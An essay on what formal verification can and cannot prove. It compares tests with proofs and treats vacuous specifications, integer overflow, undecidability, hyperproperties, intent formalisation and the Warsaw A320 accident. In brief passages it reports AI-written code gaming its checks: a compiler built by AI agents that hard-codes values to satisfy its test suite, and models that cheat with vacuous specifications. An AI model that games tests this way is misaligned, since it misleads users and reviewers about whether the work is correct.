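# The limits of formal verification as a way to close evaluation gaps

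## What a test shows and what a proof shows

Formal verification means proving that a program does what a written specification requires, with a machine checking each proof. Engineers have mostly used it for software whose faults are expensive. For example, Amazon Web Services verified the engine behind its access-control language Cedar, and Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt (Leonardo de Moura, 2026, *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*). In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says formal verification has been a fringe pursuit for decades and expects AI to bring it into ordinary software engineering. Interest has grown partly because AI systems now write so much code. People judge that code mainly by running tests, which leave an evaluation gap, a difference between what tests or benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) show about a system and how it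 behaves in use.

The intent behind a program is what the user or client wants from it, which may be unstated or expressed in ordinary language. A specification states in a formal language what the program must do, precisely enough for a machine to check. It usually consists of a precondition, which must hold of the input before a function runs, and a postcondition, which must hold of the result afterwards. A verifier is a program that checks whether code meets its specification for every input that satisfies the precondition.

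### Five tests

An absolute value function takes a whole number x and returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. In OpenJDK's Java source code, its body is one line.

A programmer runs the absolute-value function on −7, −1, 0, 1 and 12 and gets 7, 1, 0, 1 and 12. All five tests pass, which shows that the function is right on those five inputs. An ordinary Java integer has 32 bits, so it can take about 4.3 billion values. A function that stored these five answers in a table and returned 99 for everything else would also pass. Something similar has happened in AI-written code. De Moura reports that a C compiler Anthropic built with AI agents contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite.

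With a single 32-bit argument, a patient tester could actually run every case. Two such arguments already give 2<sup>64</sup> combinations, and at a billion tests a second those would take nearly six centuries. So testers sample. Suppose they draw k inputs independently at random, and the program fails on a fraction ε of the inputs they draw from. The probability that every test passes is then

(1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>.

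If a bug affects one input in 10,000, a thousand tests on randomly chosen inputs have about a 90% chance of all passing (0.9999<sup>1000</sup>). Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues give this calculation as an illustration in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. They do not claim that it describes real test suites, whose writers deliberately choose awkward inputs. Choosing inputs this way helps only with the kinds of bug that the test writers have thought of. For example, Java's built-in binary search computed the middle of a range by adding its two ends, and for nearly a decade nobody noticed that the sum overflowed on very large arrays.

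Benchmarks for AI systems also have too few tests to catch every error. A later version of HumanEval, an early set of short programming tasks, added many more tests, and Amrollahi and colleagues report that roughly a third of the solutions that had passed before failed the new version. On SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from real bug reports, added tests exposed 92 wrong patches and showed that leaderboard scores were 6 to 7 points too high. The expanded test suites are still finite, so they can miss errors too.

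### A proof, and a function that does nothing

A proof covers the untested inputs because it treats x as a symbol. The absolute-value function has two paths. If x is below zero, it returns −x, which is above zero. Otherwise it returns x, which is at least zero. These two cases cover every integer, so the result is never negative. A verifier works in much the same way. It turns the code and its specification into logical statements, one for each path, and tries to prove them all. If it succeeds, the code meets the specification on every input. It may fail on a correct program, because no algorithm can always decide whether a given program meets its specification.

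The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses this same function. It starts with the postcondition that the result is at least 0, which the verifier proves. The tutorial then replaces the body with one that always returns 0, and the new function also meets the postcondition. For 32-bit integers, "at least 0" allows half of all possible results for each input. A specification is vacuous if a program can meet it without doing the required work, and a proof against such a specification shows very little. The useless function would have failed the first of the five tests, which checks that −7 gives 7.

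A weak postcondition also limits what Dafny can prove about code that calls the function. To keep checking fast, Dafny checks a caller using only the called function's postcondition, not its body. If the postcondition is only that the result is at least 0, Dafny cannot prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3. An exact postcondition fixes this by requiring that, for input x, the result y is at least 0 and equals either x or −x. This permits only one result for each input, and Dafny proves that the function meets the requirement for all integers.

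### The number with no opposite

The integers in that proof are the mathematical ones, which have no largest or smallest member. A 32-bit integer runs from −2<sup>31</sup> to 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, so −2<sup>31</sup> (−2,147,483,648) has no positive counterpart. To negate a number, the machine flips every bit and adds one. The bits of −2<sup>31</sup> are a 1 followed by 31 zeros. Flipping them gives a 0 followed by 31 ones, and adding one restores the original bits, so negating −2<sup>31</sup> returns −2<sup>31</sup>. Java's absolute-value function therefore returns a negative number for this one input, which OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact* calls surprising but true.

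The proof is mathematically valid, but its environment model, the set of assumptions it makes about hardware, libraries, networks, people and the physical world, is false of the machine. Random testing would hardly have helped, because a million random inputs have about a 99.98% chance of missing this case. The case does occur in practice. *MathAbsoluteNegative*, a warning in the Java bug checker Error Prone, covers code that passes random numbers or fingerprints through the function to make them positive and, very rarely, gets a negative number back.

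A verifier with a better model finds the fault. *Proof of Programs with Frama-C* (Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles, 2013) sets the function as an exercise for Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs. The exact postcondition fails to verify there, because −x overflows at the bottom of the range. The course slides *Frama-C y su plugin WP* add a precondition that excludes the lowest integer, which then requires a proof for every caller that it never passes that number. OpenJDK added a second function that raises an error on the lowest integer, and left the old one unchanged. Both repairs are sound, and which one is better cannot be settled by proof, because it depends on what the function's users want. Kosmatov and colleagues warn that a specification must reflect the informal requirement and should not be changed merely to get a proof through.

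Blanchard (2020), in *Introduction to C program proof with Frama-C and its WP plugin*, sorts bugs into three kinds. A program can break the rules of its language, break its specification, or meet a specification that doesn't match what its author intended. His example of the third kind is a function that must return the position of the smallest value in an array, where the specification omits the requirement to return the first position when several values are equally small. Proof removes the first two kinds of bug but not the third. Blanchard acknowledges the cynical view that a proven program has only the bugs of its specification, and argues that this is still a big step. It is, but his three kinds don't include errors caused by a false model of the environment.

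The trusted computing base is everything a proof relies on without proving: the specification, the verifier, the compiler, the runtime (the support code that runs alongside the program) and the hardware. Its size varies widely between tools. Slides from the project behind Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, call Dafny's trusted base vast. For SampCert, a privacy library proved in Lean, the slides include the tool that extracts the runnable code in the trusted base, but not Lean's compiler.

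### Two positions

De Moura, who started Lean in 2013, is optimistic about formal verification. He argues that specifications, though not always easy to write, are easier than optimised code, because code has to be fast and handle every detail of how a result is produced, while a specification only has to say what the result is. He also suggests using a slow program that is obviously right as the specification of a fast one. The user and an AI system write the slow version together, and the AI then writes the fast version and proves that the two agree. People would review the short, slow version and leave the long, fast one to the machine. De Moura calls testing and proof complementary, but he expects proof to become the stronger approach as AI makes it much easier. As a first sign of this, he cites lean-zip, a compression library that an AI agent rewrote in Lean and proved to restore the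 original data.

How much shorter a specification is than the code depends on the program. For absolute value it is no shorter, and the Dafny tutorial notes that the full postconditions nearly repeat the body. For Fibonacci numbers it is shorter, because the definition takes only a few lines. Running that definition would be far too slow, but the verifier can prove that a fast program computes the same numbers. It also matters whether the specification is compared with code or with tests. De Moura compares it with optimised code, while Amrollahi and colleagues, who also favour proof, concede that specifications are harder to write than tests. Both can be right, in which case moving from tests to proofs reduces the work of review but adds to the work of writing.

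I think the better argument for formal verification concerns review. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a specification is one statement with a fixed meaning, so reviewers can dispute whether it captures the intent but not what it requires. With a test suite, they must guess the general rule from examples. De Moura goes further and writes that a proof cannot be gamed. That is true only if the specification is tight enough to exclude programs like the function that always returns 0. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that a model can cheat with vacuous specifications, and their remedy is to have experts review each specification when a benchmark is built.

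The sceptical position comes from work on benchmarks. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how to measure AI systems once people can no longer write hard enough questions or check the answers. It considers formal verification as a possible solution and lists three limits.

The first limit of formal verification is coverage, since many important tasks are hard to formalise. Even in mathematics, formalising an ordinary proof takes expertise and often more effort than the original proof took. The second is the correctness of the specification, since a solution can satisfy a specification that is itself wrong. The third is scalability, since proof assistants need a lot of human guidance on difficult problems. Marro and colleagues argue that handing this work to AI doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then verify the AI's proofs. They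 argue that a person who can inspect a proof because it is short could have checked the solution informally, while a proof too long to inspect leaves the person trusting the system under evaluation. They conclude that formal verification complements other methods of evaluation but cannot replace them.

Nobody has to read a long formal proof to trust it. Every step must follow one of a fixed set of rules, and a proof checker goes through the steps and rejects the proof at the first one that doesn't. De Moura puts the size of Lean's checker at a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit in full. A longer proof takes more machine time to check but requires no more trust in its author, human or machine. The checker itself could have a bug, so several groups have written independent checkers, and the Lean project compares their results to find disagreements.

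So the dilemma fails as stated, but the reply answers only part of one limit, because somebody still has to find the proof. That has been taking less time. According to the Lean slides, a researcher working with Claude produced 39,000 lines of proof about a programming language in 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. The estimate is rough and the hardest steps still needed a person, but scalability looks like the limit that better AI will ease most. The reply does not address coverage or the correctness of the specification. The checker has nothing to check where no specification exists, and it accepts a valid proof even if the statement proved is the wrong one. Marro and colleagues make a version of this point that still holds after the reply, which is that whoever uses such a tool must make sure its input is well specified.

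"Coverage" can mean two things. Scope coverage is the share of the code or tasks for which people can write and check a specification, which is what Marro and colleagues mean by the term. Behaviour coverage is the share of the required behaviour that a given specification constrains, and a specification that covers all of it is faithful. More of one tends to mean less of the other. Dafny automatically checks every method for division by zero and out-of-range array positions, which gives wide scope but constrains little of what the program is for. An exact postcondition constrains all of the required behaviour, but someone has to write it for each function, and it is hard to see what they would write for a web page or a chat assistant. Specifications between these extremes differ in how much work they take to check.

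The two positions thus disagree largely about how much of both kinds of coverage people can get at once, and with how much effort. Theory sets some bounds on that. Case reports describe systems that failed because a requirement or an environment model was wrong, and researchers have looked for bugs in verified software. Experiments with language models measure how well they write specifications and what happens when a proof checker replaces tests. Surveys and user studies record whether people can read and write specifications as well as the hopeful position requires, and work on neural networks examines the question for programs for which nobody has an exact postcondition.

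## Theory: what a specification can say and what it costs to check

Mathematics partly determines how much of both kinds of coverage people can get at once. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always stops and gives the right answer. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that almost no question about what programs do is decidable. His theorem covers every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack, such as "returns the square of its input" or "never returns a negative number".

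The proof shows that any such algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already proved undecidable. Suppose an algorithm could always recognise programs that compute squares. Take any program *a* and any input *i*, and write a new program *t* that first runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result, and then returns the square of its own input. If *a* stops on *i*, then *t* computes squares. If *a* runs forever, *t* never returns anything. Applying the algorithm to *t* would therefore reveal whether *a* stops on *i*, which is the halting problem. Much the same construction works for every property the theorem covers.

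Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that always answers correctly for every program, but a particular program can still be proved correct. A verifier can leave some programs undecided, as Dafny does when it fails to prove a correct one. Programmers can supply a proof, so the machine only has to check it. Language designers can restrict which programs people can write until the question becomes decidable. Every grade of specification relies on at least one of these ways around the theorem.

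### Crashes and types

The most basic specification is that a program doesn't crash, for example by dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Nobody has to write this specification for each function, because it follows from the rules of the language. Whether a program meets it is still undecidable, so tools designed to catch every possible crash must sometimes warn of one that cannot happen. The programmer then adds a precondition or rewrites the code until the proof succeeds.

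Type checking avoids the theorem because it applies rules to a program's text rather than its behaviour. In simple type systems it is decidable and fast, but it rejects some harmless programs, such as one that adds a number to a word in a branch that never runs. Programmers write few extra annotations, and the compiler checks every program in the language, so types have very wide scope coverage. However, they capture little of a program's purpose. The type of Java's absolute-value function requires only that the result be a 32-bit integer, so it permits all 4.3 billion of them, including the negative ones.

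Engineers who use SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with its own verifier, choose explicitly how much to prove. AdaCore's *New SPARK Adoption Guidance Published* describes four levels. Stone requires only that the code stay within the subset. Bronze adds proofs that variables have values before they are used and that data flows correctly, and AdaCore recommends it for as much of the code as possible. Silver requires proof that the code has no run-time errors and is meant for critical software. Gold requires proof of "key integrity properties". This is a vendor's advice about its own product, but it shows where the vendor expects proof to be worth the effort.

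The few reports from projects are consistent with this. *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK* (2017) describes two trials at Thales, an electronics and defence company. In one, engineers aimed for Stone on 300,000 lines of radar software and were still working towards it after several days of substantial manual rewriting. The other aimed to show that a small numerical function met its low-level requirements. The same slides list past projects at Altran UK, an engineering firm. Software for the C130J transport aircraft reached Bronze for Lockheed Martin but Gold for the Royal Air Force and BAE Systems, so the level seems to depend on what a customer will pay for as well as on the code.

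### Behaviour over time

Many requirements concern the order of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses them as formulas about a trace, the sequence of states a system passes through in one run. Its operator G means "at every point from now on", and F means "now or at some later point". The formula G(request → F response) requires that every request eventually gets a response.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives two examples of requirements: a system must eventually respond to every request, and it may not write to the network after reading from a file. The file rule is a safety property, which forbids something bad. To prove it, an engineer looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. The response rule is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen. Proving it requires finding a quantity that decreases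 as the system runs but cannot decrease forever. Every property of single traces combines a safety property and a liveness property. No finite test can refute a pure liveness property, because the response may still come after the test ends.

Checking an LTL formula is decidable if the system is a model with finitely many states. A model checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate the formula, then searches for one that the model also allows. If there is none, the property holds. For a fixed formula, this check takes nondeterministic logarithmic space in the size of the model (Finkbeiner, 2025, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*), so the time grows at most polynomially. Deciding whether any trace could satisfy an LTL formula, which helps to catch contradictory requirements, is PSPACE-complete. It needs only polynomial memory, but every known algorithm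 can take exponential time.

The practical obstacle to model checking is the number of states in the model. A system with 50 on/off variables can have 2<sup>50</sup> states, about a million billion. Model checking therefore suits circuits, protocols and control logic, where the state is small or engineers can build a small model of it. Building that model is most of the human work. The proof then holds for the model, but it doesn't show that the real program behaves the same way.

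### Contracts and loops

Dafny's preconditions and postconditions are first-order, so they can use "for all" and "there exists" over numbers, array positions and other data. This is enough to require that an array is sorted or that a search returns the first match. To prove its logical statements about the code, Dafny uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver shows that no values can break the contract, the proof is complete.

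Solvers can always decide formulas that only add and compare integers and contain no quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"), although this problem is already NP-complete. Once formulas can also multiply integers and use quantifiers, no algorithm decides every case. The solver must then use heuristics to choose which instances of a "for all" to try. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) gives the example of proving that 97 is prime from the usual definition. The solver must check every possible divisor up to 96, and it may not do so without help.

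Loops take much of the human work. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. It starts with s = 0 and i = 0, and while i is below n it raises i by one and adds the new i to s. The postcondition is s = n(n + 1)/2. Dafny cannot run the loop for every n, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant:

s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n.

Dafny checks that the invariant holds before the loop, where both sides of the equation are 0. It then checks that one pass through the loop preserves the invariant, which is true because i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. When the loop stops, i is no longer below n, so i equals n and the invariant becomes the postcondition.

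Without the invariant, Dafny would reject this correct program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns of this failure and the opposite one, where a program verifies because its specification is too weak. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) describes writing such annotations as the main bottleneck in formal software development. In practice, this grade is mostly limited to functions and modules. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that VeriStruct, an AI-assisted system, verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules, including linked lists and hash maps.

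### Higher-order specifications

Proof assistants such as Lean let people quantify over functions, sets and whole systems. A compiler's specification can require that, for every source program, the compiled code behaves only in ways the source allows. The languages of these proof assistants can express almost anything that mathematicians can state precisely.

Checking a finished proof is decidable and usually quick, but finding one is harder than at any lower grade. In pure first-order logic, a systematic search eventually finds a proof of every valid statement, though it may run forever on an invalid one. Second-order logic, which quantifies over sets, lacks even this guarantee because, as Clarkson and Schneider point out, it has no complete set of rules that a machine could apply. People therefore have to guide the proofs, and the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel took many person-years.

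Few components have been verified at this level, and they are ones whose faults would affect everything built on them. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) names an operating-system kernel, a C compiler, distributed systems and a cryptographic library. One of the distributed systems was written in Dafny, so not all of these proofs came from proof assistants. First-order contracts are enough for some large systems, so the choice of tool depends on the project.

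### Secrecy and other comparisons between runs

All the examples so far check one run at a time, which is not enough for secrecy. Suppose two programs each read a secret bit, and one always prints 0 while the other always prints 1. Both keep the secret. If we write each run as (secret, output), the first program has the runs (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the second has (0, 1) and (1, 1). A specification that checks runs one at a time must permit all four to accept both programs. It then also accepts a program that prints the secret, because that program's runs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

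Clarkson and Schneider introduced hyperproperties to state such requirements. A trace property P is a set of traces, and a system with the set of traces T satisfies it if every trace in T is also in P (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if T itself is a member of H (T ∈ H). Hyperproperties can express noninterference, the requirement that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. A limit on mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

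Engineers often build verified software by proving properties of an abstract design that leaves some choices open, then writing code that settles those choices. This last step preserves any property of single runs, but it may not preserve secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the secret bit. The design satisfies a policy that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. Code that always outputs the secret bit is a legitimate implementation of that design, yet it reveals the secret on every run.

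*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, which extends LTL with "for all traces" and "there exists a trace". With l as the public input and o as the public output, one secrecy policy reads:

∀π ∀π′. (l<sub>π</sub> ↔ l<sub>π′</sub>) → G(o<sub>π</sub> ↔ o<sub>π′</sub>).

One security policy requires that any two runs with the same public input look the same to a public observer. A model checker can test this by placing two copies of the system side by side and checking an ordinary temporal property of the pair. Generalised noninterference, a policy for systems that make arbitrary choices, is harder to check. It requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public behaviour of the second.

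Switching from "for all" to "there exists" makes a formula harder to check. According to Finkbeiner, checking a finite model against a formula with no switch takes nondeterministic logarithmic space in the size of the model, as it does for LTL. One switch raises this to PSPACE, and each further switch adds an exponential. Deciding whether any system could satisfy a formula is PSPACE-complete when there is no switch, but undecidable in general for formulas that go from "for all" to "there exists".

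Finkbeiner's survey deals mainly with circuits and finite-state models, though some of the methods extend to software with unlimited state. People must also choose the right policy before any checking starts. Clarkson and Schneider found no universally accepted definition of an information-flow policy, a rule about who may learn what.

### A pattern with exceptions

Across these grades, the more a specification language can express, the less software people usually check with it. Several results and a lot of practical experience support this trade-off between expressivity and scope coverage, but it is not a single theorem. Rice's theorem cannot establish it, because the simple property "this program sometimes returns 0" and full correctness are both undecidable.

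The difficulty of checking a specification does not rise steadily with the expressivity of its logic. HyperLTL formulas that don't alternate between universal and existential quantifiers can compare runs, which LTL cannot, yet the memory needed to check them grows with the size of the model at the same order as for LTL. Finkbeiner also describes HyperQPTL, a logic that is strictly more expressive than HyperLTL and still has a decidable model-checking problem. An even more expressive logic, S1S[E], can state that a Turing machine halts, so its model-checking problem is undecidable.

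Labour explains much of the pattern. Someone has to write the specification, invariants and proof hints for each piece of code, and organisations pay for that only where faults are expensive. AI may reduce this cost considerably, which would bring richer specifications to more software. But AI cannot make an undecidable problem decidable, so automatic proof will still fail on some correct programs.

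Restricted languages are the main exception. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* places specifications on a spectrum from partial to complete. Tests are at the partial end and fix the result for particular inputs. Code contracts, which are assertions that a program checks as it runs, come next, followed by logical contracts, which need a verifier. Domain-specific languages, each made for one narrow field, are at the complete end, where a tool can generate correct code from the specification.

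One such language, 3D, describes the layout of binary messages. A tool called EverParse turns a 3D description into a parser in C or Rust that is provably correct and memory-safe. Lahiri reports that researchers produced verified parsers for 20 network formats with 3DGen, a system of AI agents that translates the prose of internet standards into 3D. People can cover a parser's full behaviour this way without writing a proof for each parser, because parsing binary messages is a narrow job. 3D would not help with a payroll system, for example. A 3D description can also misstate the standard, so 3DGen generates tests to check it.

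### Five lists out of sixty-five

It is hard to judge whether a specification is complete, even for a task as simple as finding the elements that two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for this task with two postconditions: every element of the result must occur in both lists, and no element may occur twice in the result. Expert reviewers labelled this specification strong, although a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

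Suppose the inputs are [1,2,3] and [2,3,4]. There are 65 lists without duplicates that use only the numbers 1 to 4: the empty list, four lists of one element, 12 of two, 24 of three and 24 of four. The specification rules out any list that contains 1 or 4, which leaves five.

| Specification | Lists it accepts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No duplicates | every duplicate-free list over 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 65 |
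| Also, if an element is in the result, it is in both inputs | [ ], [2], [3], [2,3], [3,2] | 5 |
| "If and only if" in place of "if" | [2,3], [3,2] | 2 |
| Also, ascending order | [2,3] | 1 |

The specification rejects 60 of the 65 lists but is incomplete, because a function that always returns the empty list meets it. Lahiri repairs it by replacing "if" with "if and only if", so that every shared element must appear in the result. The method in his earlier paper had exposed the fault automatically by changing correct outputs and checking whether the specification still accepted them.

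Whether the specification should accept both lists depends on what the user wants. Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for every admissible input, and weak if it permits more than one for some input. The repaired specification is still weak by this definition, since it permits two orders. But if the user doesn't care about order, it is faithful, and requiring ascending order would reject correct programs.

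Dafny can sometimes prove that a specification is strong in this sense. Silva and colleagues call a function twice on the same input and ask Dafny to prove, from the postcondition alone, that the results are equal. To prove that a specification is weak, they look for a second program that meets it but gives a different result. They found such a program for 19 specifications that people had labelled strong. They note that a strong specification can still describe behaviour that the user doesn't want.

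For the inputs [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the common elements could be [2], if each shared value counts once, or [2,2], if it counts as often as it occurs in both lists. The first pair of inputs had no repeated elements, so both readings gave [2,3] and no test on that pair could distinguish them. GPT-4's rule against duplicates requires [2]. With ascending order added, the repaired specification permits exactly one result for every input. But [2] is wrong if the user wanted [2,2], and only the user can decide which reading is right.

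### Intent and evidence

In his 2024 paper, Lahiri argues that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches the user's intent, because the specification is formal and the intent is not. Suppose two users type the same request for "common elements", and one wants [2] while the other wants [2,2]. An algorithm that sees only the request and a proposed specification gets the same input from both users, so it must give both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

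This limit differs from the one set by Rice's theorem. Restricting the language or supplying a proof can avoid undecidability, but neither provides the missing information about what the user wants. Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". If the user wrote the intent down formally, an algorithm could try to compare the two specifications, but the new one might also be wrong, and nobody would have checked it.

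The argument rules out a guarantee, but people can still gather evidence about intent. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a possible result is right. In Lahiri's example, the user accepts [2,3] for the first pair of lists and rejects [2,2] for the second, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that a few well-chosen questions can help people judge code much more accurately.

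Choosing the questions is the difficult part. A request that leaves thirty independent yes-or-no choices open has about a billion possible readings, but thirty well-chosen questions would be enough to separate them. TiCoder finds a question only where its candidates disagree, so if they all misread the request in the same way, it won't ask the user about the mistake. Lahiri adds that generating enough candidates for large pieces of code takes a lot of computation.

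Examples can also expose a weak specification before anyone runs the program. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses test cases that Dafny checks against the postconditions alone. With the original "common elements" specification, Dafny could not prove that the result for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] contains 2, so a test that expects [2,3] would fail and reveal the omission. The examples can also be wrong, as in the problem set that Lahiri studied in 2024, where somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25. Even correct examples leave gaps in the evidence about a specification, as they do for code, because there are only finitely many of them.

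It is unclear how to state some kinds of intent formally. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for an asynchronous event handler, which responds to events as they arrive, or for a machine-learning pipeline. The user of such a pipeline usually wants good predictions on unseen data. Requests to change existing software raise another problem. "Add caching" normally means that everything else should stay the same, so a full specification would have to describe all the existing behaviour, which often nobody has written down.

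A requirement can also sound more precise than it is. For example, a specification may limit mean response time, but Clarkson and Schneider point out that a system may have infinitely many response times, whose mean may not exist. Choosing a suitable mathematical definition can help here, but mathematics helps much less when the user wants a web page to be clear or an assistant's answer to be tactful. A specification can limit the number of words on the page or forbid certain phrases, but a program could meet both rules and still produce a confusing page or a rude answer.

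## Case reports: requirements and environment models that were wrong or incomplete

Most software requirements concern things outside the computer. A parked car should stay where it is, an aircraft should stop before the runway ends, and a message should reach only its intended recipient. A verifier checks only whether a program meets its specification, so someone has to argue separately that a program meeting the specification will have the right effect on the world.

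### Domain knowledge, specification, requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the form of that argument in 1997, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. By Zave's own account, the paper shows that when it comes to requirements the environment is the only thing that matters. A glossary based on the paper, the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, defines the parts. A requirement, R, describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge, K, describes the environment as it is without the machine or in spite of it. A specification, S, also expresses a wish, but one that programmers can implement directly. The three should fit together so that

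K, S ⊢ R,

which is how *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) writes the scheme. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S together.

R is thus the user's intent, written as a condition on the world, and K is an environment model. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that S should let programmers build the machine without any further knowledge of the environment. A proof about their program can therefore show only that it satisfies S. To conclude that R holds, one also needs a valid derivation of R from K and S, and K has to be true.

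A car with an automatic handbrake shows how this can go wrong. It is the running example of van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work. Slightly simplified, the requirement is that the handbrake comes off when the driver wants to start, and only then. The software cannot detect what a driver wants, but it does receive a signal about the motor. So its specification is to switch the brake control to "off" exactly when the motor signal reads "up". Four assumptions connect the two statements:

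1. The signal reads "up" exactly when the motor is speeding up.
2. The brake is released exactly when the control is "off".
3. The motor speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator.
4. The driver presses the accelerator exactly when she wants to start.

Each assumption lets us replace one phrase with another. The brake is released exactly when the control is "off", so exactly when the signal reads "up", so exactly when the motor speeds up, and so on until we reach the driver's wish. The derivation is valid, but the third assumption is false on a hot day, when the air conditioner also makes the motor speed up with nobody touching the accelerator. The software then releases the brake of a parked car while still meeting its specification. No proof about the code could expose this fault, because the air conditioner does not appear in S.

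Van Lamsweerde also requires that the statements be consistent with each other. Contradictory assumptions imply everything, including R, so deriving R from them is as uninformative as a proof against a vacuous specification. A tool can sometimes detect a contradiction, but checking whether the assumptions are true requires evidence about cars and drivers.

In obstacle analysis, his method for questioning them, analysts negate each doubtful assumption and work backwards to concrete events that would make the negation true. Experts then judge how likely and how serious each event is. In the handbrake case, this leads to the air conditioner, and the designers can change the rule to allow for air conditioning or give the driver a button. The method makes the search more systematic, but it can only find causes that follow from what the analysts already know about the domain. *From Failure to Alignment*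 (2026), which applies the same scheme to machine-learning systems, points out that an assumption can also be true at first and become false later.

### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Jackson used the braking logic of the Airbus A320 as an example of a wrong assumption about the world. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed and put online, describes the logic and gives a second-by-second record of the landing.

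An A320 slows down on a runway using ground spoilers, engine reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to reduce lift and add drag, and reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's computers had to confirm that it was on the ground before deploying them. The spoilers would extend if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers depended on the shock absorbers alone. The crew could not override either condition, even in an emergency.

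Air traffic control had warned the crew of wind shear, a sudden change in wind along the approach. They came in about 20 knots fast, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, in a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. The pilot landed with the aircraft banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind.

| Time (UTC) | Distance past start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right main gear touches down, at a ground speed of 170 knots |
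| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | Pilot has the reverser levers at full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left main gear touches down, at 154 knots |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | Aircraft hits the embankment |

The aircraft rolled on its right wheels for nine seconds without spoilers or reversers, using 755 m of a 2,800 m runway. The pilot tried the wheel brakes right after first contact, found that they didn't work and asked his colleague for help.

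In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the spoilers and reversers must be available once the aircraft is on the runway and must not deploy in the air. The specification mentioned only loads and wheel speeds, because those are what the sensors measure. The link between the two was the assumption that the aircraft is on the runway exactly when the sensors give the specified readings. At Warsaw nothing deployed in flight, but the assumption failed because the aircraft was on the runway before the sensors gave those readings. It was still fast enough for its wings to carry much of its weight, so the left shock absorber stayed uncompressed until the speed had dropped. Spoilers destroy that lift, so the aircraft lacked them when it needed them to put its weight on its wheels.

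Writers on requirements usually explain the accident differently. Van Lamsweerde says it "might" have resulted from the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway, which fails during aquaplaning, when tyres slide on a film of water. The accident report does find aquaplaning, but says it was fully developed only on the last part of the runway, and ties the nine-second delay to the left shock absorber. Either the wheel signal or the shock absorber signal alone would have released the spoilers, so both must have been missing, and both assumptions may well have been false at once.

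The report is inconsistent about the wheel brakes. According to its narrative, the brakes had to wait for the wheels to reach 72 knots, which happened about four seconds after the left gear touched down. According to its system description, the brakes don't depend on the 72-knot condition but on a reference speed that a computer calculates. Inconsistencies like this are easy to miss in prose. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the flight manual's account of the same systems into a formal notation, which helped him find ambiguities and omissions in the account. Formalising a description can therefore be useful even if nobody uses the result to prove anything.

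The investigators ranked the crew's decisions first among the causes and the design of the braking systems second, as a limit on what the crew could do. The pilots landed long and fast with a tailwind they could have read off their displays, and they could still have gone around. A rough calculation suggests that the braking delay still mattered. The report gives an average deceleration of about 2.1 m/s² for the roll along the runway. At that rate, an aircraft moving at 170 knots (87.5 m/s) needs 87.5²/(2 × 2.1), or about 1,820 m, to stop, and 2,030 m remained when the right wheels touched down. The margin is thin, and the calculation assumes that all the braking systems would have deployed immediately, so it doesn't settle whether the aircraft would have stopped on the runway.

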